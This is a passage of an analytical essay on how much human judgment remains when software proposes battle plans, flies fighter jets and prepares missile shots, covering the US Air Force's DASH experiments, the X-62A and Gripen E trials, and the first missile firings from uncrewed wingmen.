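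Inserted false cues could also counter automation bias, which reliable software can make worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who sees a false cue every day has a reason to keep checking. But approving a test cue must not release a weapon, and an operator who suspects a test might hesitate over a real missile. Using recorded imagery or a simulator avoids both dangers, but it tests how people behave when they know that nothing is at stake.

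If an operator rejects all of 20 inserted false cues, the true value of r could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 rejections without a mistake. The test would also cover only errors of commission. To measure errors of omission, the trainers would have to put something important in the picture that the software leaves unmarked, as Yeh, Wickens and Seagull did with the nuclear device.

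## The US Air Force's experiments with software that proposes battle plans

Air battle managers direct aircraft in battle, usually from a control centre on the ground or a radar aircraft. They match aircraft and weapons to targets while new tasks keep arriving. In 2025 the US Air Force began DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments in Las Vegas in which software proposes plans and crews choose among them. These crews have to judge whole plans, whereas people in the cueing experiments judged one label or one piece of advice at a time.

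Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager who took part, describes the work in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). One strike may need a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. Battle managers also have to consider the weather and the risk to civilians. He says that finding all of this and fitting it together is very slow.

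### Fifty-two decisions

The software follows a model that the Air Force has been developing since 2022, the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who led the work, complained to Brown, in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, that calling battle management an art ends a conversation to which science could contribute. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025), the model divides command and control into 52 choices and lists the information a person needs for each. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, and each feeds the next. The DASH experiments have concentrated on three:

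- "Perceive actionable entity" determines which actions towards an object are possible, permissible and desirable.
- "Match effectors" finds the best available weapon system for a target.
- "Generate battle courses of action" builds the full plan, including support such as refuelling.

The model is supposed to show which choices suit a machine and which need a person. Like the centaur model, Zall leaves moral judgments to people. But the first function in the list involves both calculation and moral judgment. It covers whether a strike is possible, which is largely a matter of calculation, and whether it is permissible and desirable, which the crew over Serbia had to judge when they saw the church. In the first DASH experiment, software also made recommendations on whether a strike was permissible and desirable.

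The Air Force hasn't finished dividing decisions between humans and machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the model should help future leaders decide where to limit the machine for ethical reasons.

### Five rounds in Las Vegas

The Air Force keeps the experiments unclassified so that software companies can take part. A round typically lasts two weeks, and developers write or adapt their tools while battle managers beside them point out mistakes.

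In April 2025, four company teams and an Air Force team worked with American and Canadian battle managers on the first function. The crews ran a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025).

DASH 2, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. In the scenario, a "blue" force attacked into "red" territory and then withdrew. The crews could also call on Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. For each task, the software produced a ranked list of weapon systems, often with reasons for the ranking.

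British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians for DASH 3, a September 2025 experiment that tested whole plans. The crews' tasks included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

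The May 2026 round, called MASH, linked all three functions. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes crews from the Air Force and Space Force using tools from different companies in sequence. A member of the Space Force led the crew in the next round, in July 2026. In *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, Henley (2026) reports that this round covered recommended actions against targets and full plans. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while the crew was working.

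| Round | Speed | Number of options | Errors or workable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Crews with software decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | Software errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many | Software errors on par with human errors; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for crews | More than the crews, no figure given | Best tool 97%, crews 48% |
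| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one officer | No figure given | No figure given |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given |

The speed figures for DASH 2 vary widely. Ohlund said the software was sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from this that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. None of these figures includes the time a crew needs to check the plans.

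### What counted as workable

The gap between 97 and 48 percent in DASH 3 is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these figures as the shares of plans considered "viable and tactically valid", but the Air Force's public accounts don't explain who scored the plans or by what criteria. The tools took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of aircraft, so a plan probably counted as viable if it stayed within limits like these. That is a lower standard than a commander should use when deciding whether to approve a plan.

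Weather could also have affected the score. Claude said the errors in DASH 2 were subtle, such as a plan that failed to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, as airfield closures or delays. A plan with the wrong sensor for fog might therefore have passed.

Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. Most participants knew Air Force air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems involving several services, with one hour to solve them. One of the crew had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered some of this under pressure, and the software did not. The company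 with the best tool had also cleaned up the data and reworked the documents so that its software could use them.

So the 48 percent comes from crews working outside their training, and the 97 percent comes from the best of several tools after careful preparation. The official account doesn't give the other tools' scores. I still expect software to beat people at keeping track of 20 pages of figures, which is a real part of the job. But we can't tell much from this result about how an experienced crew would do with familiar aircraft.

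Practice may explain some of the gains in other rounds. In DASH 1, the crews ran the scenario without software first, so they had already tackled a similar problem by the time they used it. Captain Adam Sochia reported that his crew at MASH completed five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one a week earlier. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the MASH data was still under way.

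A more basic gap is that the DASH 3 figures don't show how crews and software performed together. In Ciancarini and Pareschi's notation, they give P(H), the crews' score, and P(A), the best tool's score, but not P(H+A), the share of workable plans after a crew had chosen from the software's list. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says that DASH 2 compared crews alone with crews using software, but the validity figure it publishes is for one tool's recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tend to lower the score when the machine alone does better than they do, and P(H+A) would show whether these crews did.

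### Minotaurs

*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) predicts that many military teams will be minotaurs rather than centaurs, after the mythical creature with a bull's head and a man's body. Artificial intelligence would choose the targets and set the goals, and people would carry out its instructions.

Software is advancing faster than robot bodies. Computers are good at planning and calculation, but robots are bad at crossing mud, clearing a building or loading a gun. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms already decide what to fetch and people fetch it. A military equivalent would be a gun crew that hauls and loads the weapon while a computer picks the targets and aims.

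Sparrow and Henschke also think machine direction could save lives. They expect faster identification of targets to give the enemy fewer chances to shoot and to prevent friendly fire, although the Patriot losses show that it can also cause friendly fire. If minotaur teams win battles, a country fighting for a just cause has a moral reason to use them, and competition will push other countries to follow.

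All of this can happen without anyone formally putting a machine in command. Because of automation bias, people hesitate to contradict a system that is usually right. When the system also draws on more sensors than they can see, overruling it may endanger their comrades, and they gradually come to treat its advice as an order. For this reason, Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, which Scharre presents as a model centaur, is already a minotaur.

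They worry that a machine that sends soldiers to their deaths might treat them as mere tools, although they concede that human commanders sometimes do the same. They also admit that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is exaggerated, because a team that looks like a minotaur to the soldiers in it may have a human general in command.

Sparrow and Henschke's argument about bodies is weakest in the air. They point out that flying is comparatively easy for machines, so an air force may not need people as the body for very long. Their argument about deference is the one that applies to DASH, because battle managers work with information, which is where the software is strongest.

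In the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a recorded debate, Scharre conceded much to Sparrow. He agreed that software had overtaken robots, and said that in chess, which he had used as a model for war in 2016, the human now "just gets in the way". He also described Kasparov's newer "shepherd" model, in which a person chooses the right AI system for each job but no longer plays alongside it.

He defended the freedom to choose how to use technology. The technology alone doesn't determine this, he said, since China and the United States use facial recognition very differently. He said some tasks should stay with humans even if machines could do them, and called decisions about the use of force the essence of the military profession. He observed that armed forces adopt AI slowly, and put its share of the Pentagon's budget at about 1 percent.

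Sparrow answered that an enemy might not leave much choice. If an adversary hands command to machines and starts winning, the objection that following a machine's orders is dehumanising becomes hard to defend. A country also could not easily switch back, because generals who no longer run battles will lose the skill. I find Sparrow more convincing about the pressure to hand over command, and Scharre more convincing about the remedy. If some decisions are to stay with people, someone has to name them in advance, which the Air Force's model is supposed to do.

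### What a list leaves to the crew

In principle, the DASH crews are centaurs. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* compares the intended software to a staff officer who drafts plans, not a commander who orders lethal force. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the unit that hosts the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision. But Ohlund expects a move towards what he calls "human-on-the-loop", where the computer makes, sorts and orders all the recommendations and the person makes "some final decisions". By the usual definition, this still keeps a human in the loop, but it is also close to what Sparrow and Henschke describe.

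People still set the aims. The documents for DASH 3 included the commander's intent, a broad statement of what the operation should achieve, and the DASH 2 tools could rank options by it. But the company with the best DASH 3 tool had "translated all the narratives" for its software. For example, a commander might write that a bridge should survive if at all possible. A developer may have to turn that phrase into a rule or a number, and a crew looking at a ranked list would not see how much weight the bridge had received.

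The software's list can give crews options they would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He added that he lacks the training to make full use of other services' systems. He is therefore least equipped to check the suggestions he would not have thought of himself.

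The crew can add an option more easily than the commander can. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of the DASH 3 output "about 80% solutions" and treated it as a starting point rather than just choosing from it. But air battle managers have no authority to order a space or cyber operation. Ohlund wants them to pass a "menu of decisions" to the commander who has that authority, and that commander may never learn which options the software ranked low or the crew left out.

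Whether a crew can spot a bad plan depends heavily on how many plans it has to read. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions and three minutes per problem, or about 0.6 seconds per solution. Nobody can read that fast, so the software's ranking determines which plans the crew considers, much as the Longbow radar's ranking does.

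Suppose the crew looks only at the top three plans, and each has a 70 percent chance of being workable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one plan works is 97 percent, and the chance that at least one doesn't is 66 percent. The list very likely contains a workable plan, but someone still has to identify it. In practice, several plans may also share the same flaw. A single correction to the algorithm would have raised the 70 percent tool above 90 percent, so a crew that rejected one of its plans might well have found the same flaw in the next.

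A bad plan is easier to stop than a missile because no aircraft moves until someone gives the order. The software also saves crews time, which Zall hopes people will use for moral decisions and creative solutions. Sochia's crew instead used it to do more tasks, completing five or six in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken without the software.

The published results do not include how often crews rejected a flawed plan that the software had ranked first, which is the figure that would best test the minotaur thesis. The Air Force may have the data to calculate it, because Henley reports that in July 2026 software measured the crew's process in real time during each trial. Organisers could also place a plan with a known flaw at the top of the list, like the false cues used to test airport screeners. If crews usually approved it, they would be minotaurs in practice, regardless of who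 formally made the final decision.

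## Artificial intelligence flying the X-62A and the Gripen E

In two test programmes, software has flown a fighter in mock combat with a pilot in the cockpit. The American X-62A, a modified F-16, fought close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The Swedish Gripen E fought at long range in 2025, and its software signalled to the pilot when to fire a simulated missile.

### Why software learned to dogfight first

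DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, started its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019 to increase pilots' trust in combat software. In *ACE*, DARPA's public description of the programme, a person may set the strategy and choose targets and weapons, while software handles the manoeuvring and the tactics of each fight. A pilot could then direct several uncrewed jets while software flew the pilot's own.

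In a dogfight, each pilot tries to get behind the other to shoot. DARPA (2019) considered dogfighting a good test because it has a clear objective, a measurable outcome and physical limits on what the aircraft can do. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes it as a three-dimensional geometry problem.

These features suit reinforcement learning, in which a program tries an action, receives a reward or penalty, and over many attempts finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory trained such programs for DARPA. The laboratory's simulator ran much faster than real time, and each program fought earlier versions of itself for a score. A score for shooting at an unidentified aircraft would be much harder to write, because someone would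 have to decide how large the penalty should be for being wrong about who is aboard.

In August 2020 eight teams entered their programs in a tournament of simulated dogfights. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. The pilot wore a virtual reality headset, and the program mostly won with accurate gun attacks as soon as the two aircraft met. He survived the early passes only in the last fight. But the program had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides. Its developers also had not yet trained it to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

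In these fights, the software both flew the aircraft and fired the gun. Aiming a fighter's gun means pointing the whole jet, and the chance to hit may last only a moment, so it would be hard to have a machine steer while a person fires. Firing a long-range missile is easier to separate from flying.

### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat aircraft that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, AI programs from four organisations flew it over California against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports some differences from the simulations but no major problems. For two weeks in September 2023, the software fought a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024)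 reports 21 test flights in all and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have closed a gap of 2,000 feet in just over a second.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists the safety rules that kept the jet within its flight envelope (the limits within which it can fly safely) and away from the ground and other aircraft. The Pentagon also included what it called ethical requirements: combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. Software can check much of this from positions and speeds. Geometry largely determines whether a line of fire is clear, but identifying the aircraft at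 the end of it as an enemy takes other information.

Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between programs, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). They could disengage the software at any time but never had to during the dogfights. In Scharre's terms, they were fail-safes for the flying but had nothing to judge as moral agents, because nobody was going to be killed. In a nose-to-nose pass they would have had almost no time to correct a wrong turn, so the built-in rules probably protected them better than being able to disengage the software.

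Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials refused to release the win-loss record, citing national security. But Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed fighters the AI "wins routinely", at least in the way DARPA had set up the test. He said that a very good pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act, while software takes a microsecond, and concluded that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose."

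Saving a few tenths of a second is a strong argument for letting software turn the jet. It is a weaker argument for letting software fire at a distant aircraft, because hitting the wrong one would be much worse than firing slightly later.

### Measuring pilots' trust

DARPA also wanted to know whether pilots would leave the fighting to software while they managed a wider battle. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot worked on a mission management task while monitoring software that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the software, used eye tracking to measure how much they checked on it, and estimated their mental workload. They compared these measures with the usual subjective ratings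 of trust.

Watching what pilots do is better than only asking them afterwards. But a pilot who rarely checks the software may be complacent, or may have correctly judged that it needs little checking. The Patriot crews of 2003 would presumably have scored high on trust, even though they trusted their system too much. Highland and colleagues left it to future work to distinguish appropriate trust from too much or too little.

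In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring the software and other tasks. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the software's control of it was simulated. With the system on, pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the software more and had a lower workload. Those tasks did not involve flying, so the results don't show that pilots would catch more of the software's mistakes. Testing that would require software that sometimes flies badly, which is risky in a real dogfight but should be easier to arrange when the software's control is simulated.

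### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while software flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests that September in which a person flew the X-62A and software acted as the fail-safe, blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the jet within set limits. The software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

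Another 2024 experiment came closer to the division of labour that DARPA wants. According to the University of Iowa's OPL (2024), a laboratory that works on ACE, a human "battle manager" in one jet assigned targets to two L-29 jets under AI control. The L-29s then worked together to defeat two mock enemies, using simulated sensors and weapons.

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A still had no real-world sensors as of May 2025 and had not faced uncooperative opponents. It gained sensors in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights, in which the software steered using data from an infrared sensor. Earlier flights typically used simulated data because sensor data is noisy and incomplete, according to New Atlas' *X-62A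 completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. The intercepts were an advance in flying, but the testers had chosen the target, and following a heat source doesn't establish whose aircraft it is.

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so DARPA and the Air Force have also converted F-16s from the ordinary fleet. DARPA (2026) announced in July that software was flying one of them, with a switch that lets the pilot change between human and AI control. The next stage is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who then managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far to trust such software in the confusion of war.

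### Centaur and the signal to fire

The Swedish trials tested combat beyond visual range from the start. Saab, which makes the Gripen, flew a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025 with Centaur, a software agent from the German defence company Helsing. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur had "full machine control" of the combat manoeuvres once the pilot switched it on. Saab (2025) also says that control of the jet passed to Centaur.

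Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* differs from the companies' account, saying that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed the agent's commands on the third. The first two flights may have had simulated opponents, since a crewed Gripen D served as the enemy on the third. The companies' claim that the pilot handed over control is better supported because AIN (2025) also reports it, although press accounts of the trials rely heavily on the companies. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* notes that Saab owns 5 percent of Helsing.

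Both jets on the third flight also received targeting data from an airborne early-warning aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the two jets, and sometimes cut off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur performed without it.

Centaur told the pilot when to fire. Saab says it "cued the pilot to fire", while Helsing says it "gave fire commands to the pilot". Both describe a recommendation to act, which was the riskier kind of advice in Crocoll and Coury's experiment. The pilot could ignore the recommendation and could take back control of the jet at any time. Neither company's announcement specifies how long the pilot had to respond or what evidence appeared with the signal.

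By the time the signal comes, the software has also shaped the pilot's options by choosing the approach and perhaps bringing the jet within range of the enemy's missiles. A pilot who wants another ten seconds to check the target may have to take over and turn away first. The pilot still formally decides whether to fire, but refusing becomes more dangerous, which pushes the team a little towards Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur.

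Leaving firing to the pilot seems to have been a choice for these trials more than a limit of the software. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*, lists the rules of engagement among Centaur's inputs, and target engagement and missile delivery among its outputs. Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, says the pilot will remain the commander of the aircraft.

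In November 2026 Saab announced that it had flown its own AI agent on the Gripen E. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that the agent controlled the aircraft, but does not report who would decide to fire. Saab expects operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*.

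### Few civilians and few types of aircraft

Air combat can seem the easiest setting for machine decisions because there are no civilian settlements in the air and software has only a limited number of aircraft types to learn. Ramos and Heller are both more open to autonomous weapons in the air than on the ground. A briefing from the FAA (2022), the American civil aviation regulator, lists among its assumptions that air combat is a bounded problem.

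The trials support this view for flying, but they hardly test identification. In a one-on-one fight, the only other aircraft is the opponent, so the software has no other aircraft to confuse it with. The opponents were an F-16 and a Gripen, which American and Swedish pilots would normally expect to be friendly. Recognising an aircraft's type also doesn't establish whose side it is on. For example, Russia and Ukraine both fly MiG-29s and Su-27s.

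Civilians are also less rare in the sky than assumed in the argument. Airliners and other harmless aircraft may far outnumber enemy jets, so even a low error rate could make many of the software's "enemy" labels wrong, as with the launchers among 1,000 vehicles. The Vincennes destroyed an airliner because of one mistaken label.

Misidentification has also led to friendly fire. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq flew past two US Army helicopters to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. Similar mistakes led to the Patriot and Gettysburg losses and, it seems, to the loss of the F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz.

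People made or approved most of the mistakes in these cases, so the cases don't show that people should identify aircraft unaided. Software can compare an aircraft's track with airline routes, friendly flight plans and IFF replies faster than any pilot, and the Vincennes's own system was apparently right about the airliner. A pilot helps most when there is evidence the software didn't use to label the aircraft, such as a radio call or word from a controller that a friendly jet is returning with a broken IFF.

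Identifying hostile aircraft is simpler where commanders have closed an area to civil traffic and know where every friendly aircraft is, because almost anything else there may be hostile. As with Brimstone's search area, someone first has to make sure that both conditions hold.

In 2025 Peter Nilsson, who runs Saab's advanced programmes, said the AI would move beyond air combat to attacking ground targets and air defences. Saab's own agent has already practised suppressing air defences, according to NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, a Russian summary of a FlightGlobal report. The F-15E crew over Serbia was on this kind of mission when it found a church.

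## Uncrewed wingmen that fire only on a human order

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed aircraft. Unlike the X-62A and the Gripen E, it has no pilot on board who can take back control. A person assigns it tasks, such as patrolling an area or attacking a certain target, and software does the flying. Under US Air Force rules, only a human operator may decide to release its weapons, and that decision has to reach the jet by radio.

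### Two jets and one rule

The Air Force has chosen two designs, the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril and the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics. The test versions, called YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A, first flew in the second half of 2025, and both companies won production contracts in June 2026. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports a goal of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and eventually 1,000. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, reports that they will at first mainly fight other aircraft. They will also carry sensors for crewed fighters and give the Air Force more aircraft in a war against an opponent such as China.

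The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) gives the clearest public statement of the rule: "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." The decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times.

Another official statement, Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026*, is less specific. It says a human will be in the loop "for all critical decisions" but does not list them. Firing a missile is surely a critical decision. Flying the jet into range of enemy missiles, or pointing its radar at one group of aircraft rather than another, might not count as one, but either could largely determine which shots the operator later has to consider.

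### Who did what in four missile shots

Australia was the first to fire a missile from an uncrewed wingman among the allies whose accounts identify the person responsible. On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia for the Royal Australian Air Force, took off for a test over the Woomera range. An F/A-18F Super Hornet and an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, took off from separate locations. According to Boeing (2025), an operator on the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28 in the air. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28, identified and tracked the target, and shared the data with both other aircraft. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms that the missile destroyed a Phoenix, a real jet-powered target drone.

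Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of Australia's air force, gives the same order of events in Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*. He says that information about the target passed through the E-7 before the MQ-28 received authority to deploy, engage and fire. Boeing and the government have not released the full control scheme or the chain of sensors in the last moments before launch. It is also unclear whether the Super Hornet's crew or its software identified the target.

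Boeing calls this an "autonomous" engagement. By the usual definitions the MQ-28 was semi-autonomous, because people had selected the target before it fired.

The arrangement has advantages, because the operator who approved the shot was not also flying a fighter, and the Super Hornet's crew could question a doubtful target. But a track on three screens is only one piece of evidence if it came from a single sensor. The Patriot crew in 2003 made a similar mistake when they counted the missing IFF reply twice. A separate detection by the E-7A's own powerful radar would have been a much better check than a copy of the Super Hornet's track.

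The first American shot came in July 2026, when a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. In a company statement to Trevithick's publication, Mark Shushnar of Anduril said that the software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft "fired an AIM-120 as instructed". New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that the operator was on the ground and that the jet did most of the work of locating the target. The latter claim fits poorly with Shushnar's statement that the software received the track.

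An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert, which presumably means it had no explosive warhead. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the missile tracked the target after launch, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026).

In November 2026 the YFQ-42A followed by firing an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay. Airforce Technology places the test at the China Lake range in California. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the target was again digital. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* (Rogoway, 2026) includes an Air Force statement that earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. Neither the maker's account nor the Air Force's identifies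 who supplied the target or authorised the shot. The programme's rule implies that a person did, but this is only an inference.

Turkey's Kizilelma, an uncrewed fighter made by Baykar, fired a missile at an airborne target on 29 November 2025, according to Janes. Baykar's announcement, reproduced in Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* (2025), says the aircraft's own radar detected and tracked a jet-powered target off the Black Sea coast, and the missile hit it. Two senior air force commanders watched from F-16s, but Baykar didn't say who approved the shot. In Turkish Minute's *Turkey's Kizilelma combat drone completes first radar-guided missile strike* (2025), the company describes the aircraft as "independently employing" the missile against a target beyond its operator's line of sight. The aircraft therefore had an operator,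 who may well have given the order to fire.

| Shot | Target | Who found and identified it | Who authorised the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma, November 2025 | Real jet drone | Its own radar found it; no public account of who confirmed its identity | No public account |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | Real jet drone | F/A-18F | Operator on the E-7A |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Digital | Software received a track | Operator, reportedly on the ground |
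| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Digital | No public account | No public account, though the rule requires a human |

In every case the uncrewed jet released the missile. None of the accounts reports how long the operator had to decide, what was on the operator's screen, or whether the operator could cancel the attack after giving the order.

The shots are good evidence that an uncrewed jet can carry out an order to fire, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the person giving the order would notice a wrong target. The testers had launched the target themselves or simulated it on a computer, and they knew where their own aircraft were. In terms of the rocket launcher example, b was close to 1, and even a careless operator would have approved the right target.

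### "Within pilot-defined parameters"

The July release reserves weapon decisions for a human. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapon programmes, as saying the tests showed that the aircraft can run the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true, but how much the human decides depends on the parameters.

On a narrow reading, the pilot picks out one aircraft and orders an attack on it. The software then steers into position, works out when the missile can reach the target, gives the missile the target data and launches it. The parameters limit how the software does this, perhaps by setting an area it must stay within or a deadline for firing. The software takes over Scharre's role of essential operator, while the pilot remains the moral agent.

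On a wider reading, the pilot instead describes a kind of target, such as any fighter that enters a certain block of sky in the next ten minutes and doesn't answer an IFF challenge. Heller would say that a human has decided here too, because a human wrote the rule. But the software would select the individual aircraft, so the jet would be an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. The two readings differ in the same way as Brimstone's laser and radar modes.

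In Shushnar's account of the July shot, an operator assigned the jet a particular target, which supports the narrow reading. White's phrase is consistent with either reading. The Air Force could remove the doubt by stating that a person must select each aircraft before the jet may fire at it.

Even under the narrow reading, time can pass between the order and the launch. If a pilot approves an attack on one track and the uncrewed jet needs 40 seconds to get into position, the target might cross the path of a friendly aircraft in that time, and the software could confuse the two tracks, as it might with the truck that went under a bridge. Because the approval is tied to a track number, it could then apply to an aircraft the pilot never meant to attack. One remedy would be for the approval to lapse whenever the software loses the track or cannot confirm that it has picked up the same one again.

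The gap continues after launch because an AIM-120 uses its own small radar to find the target in the last part of its flight, so an aircraft near the intended one could be at risk. Hawley explains the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 in a similar way.

### An F-22 pilot gives the orders

In October 2026 the Air Force announced that an F-22 pilot had controlled a YFQ-44A in flight earlier that month. In what the Air Force calls a "quarterback" role, the pilot sent high-level orders that software on the uncrewed jet interpreted and carried out in real time. ExecutiveGov reports that the pilot controlled only one YFQ-44A. The jet flew manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks but fired nothing, so the flight tested the pilot's control of its movements and tactics but not the approval of a real shot.

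People had controlled more than one uncrewed aircraft at once before the October flight, which involved only one. Airforce Technology's *USAF F-16, F-15 pilots in human-machine teaming demo* describes simulated air combat in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones. Chappell said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, Sydney* (2025) that an E-7A operator had also controlled two MQ-28s at once. The October flight matters more because the Air Force plans to make F-22 pilots the first to command its uncrewed wingmen from the air.

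The F-22 has one seat, so unlike the two-person crew over Serbia, a pilot with an uncrewed wingman would have to fly, give orders, watch for threats and approve shots alone.

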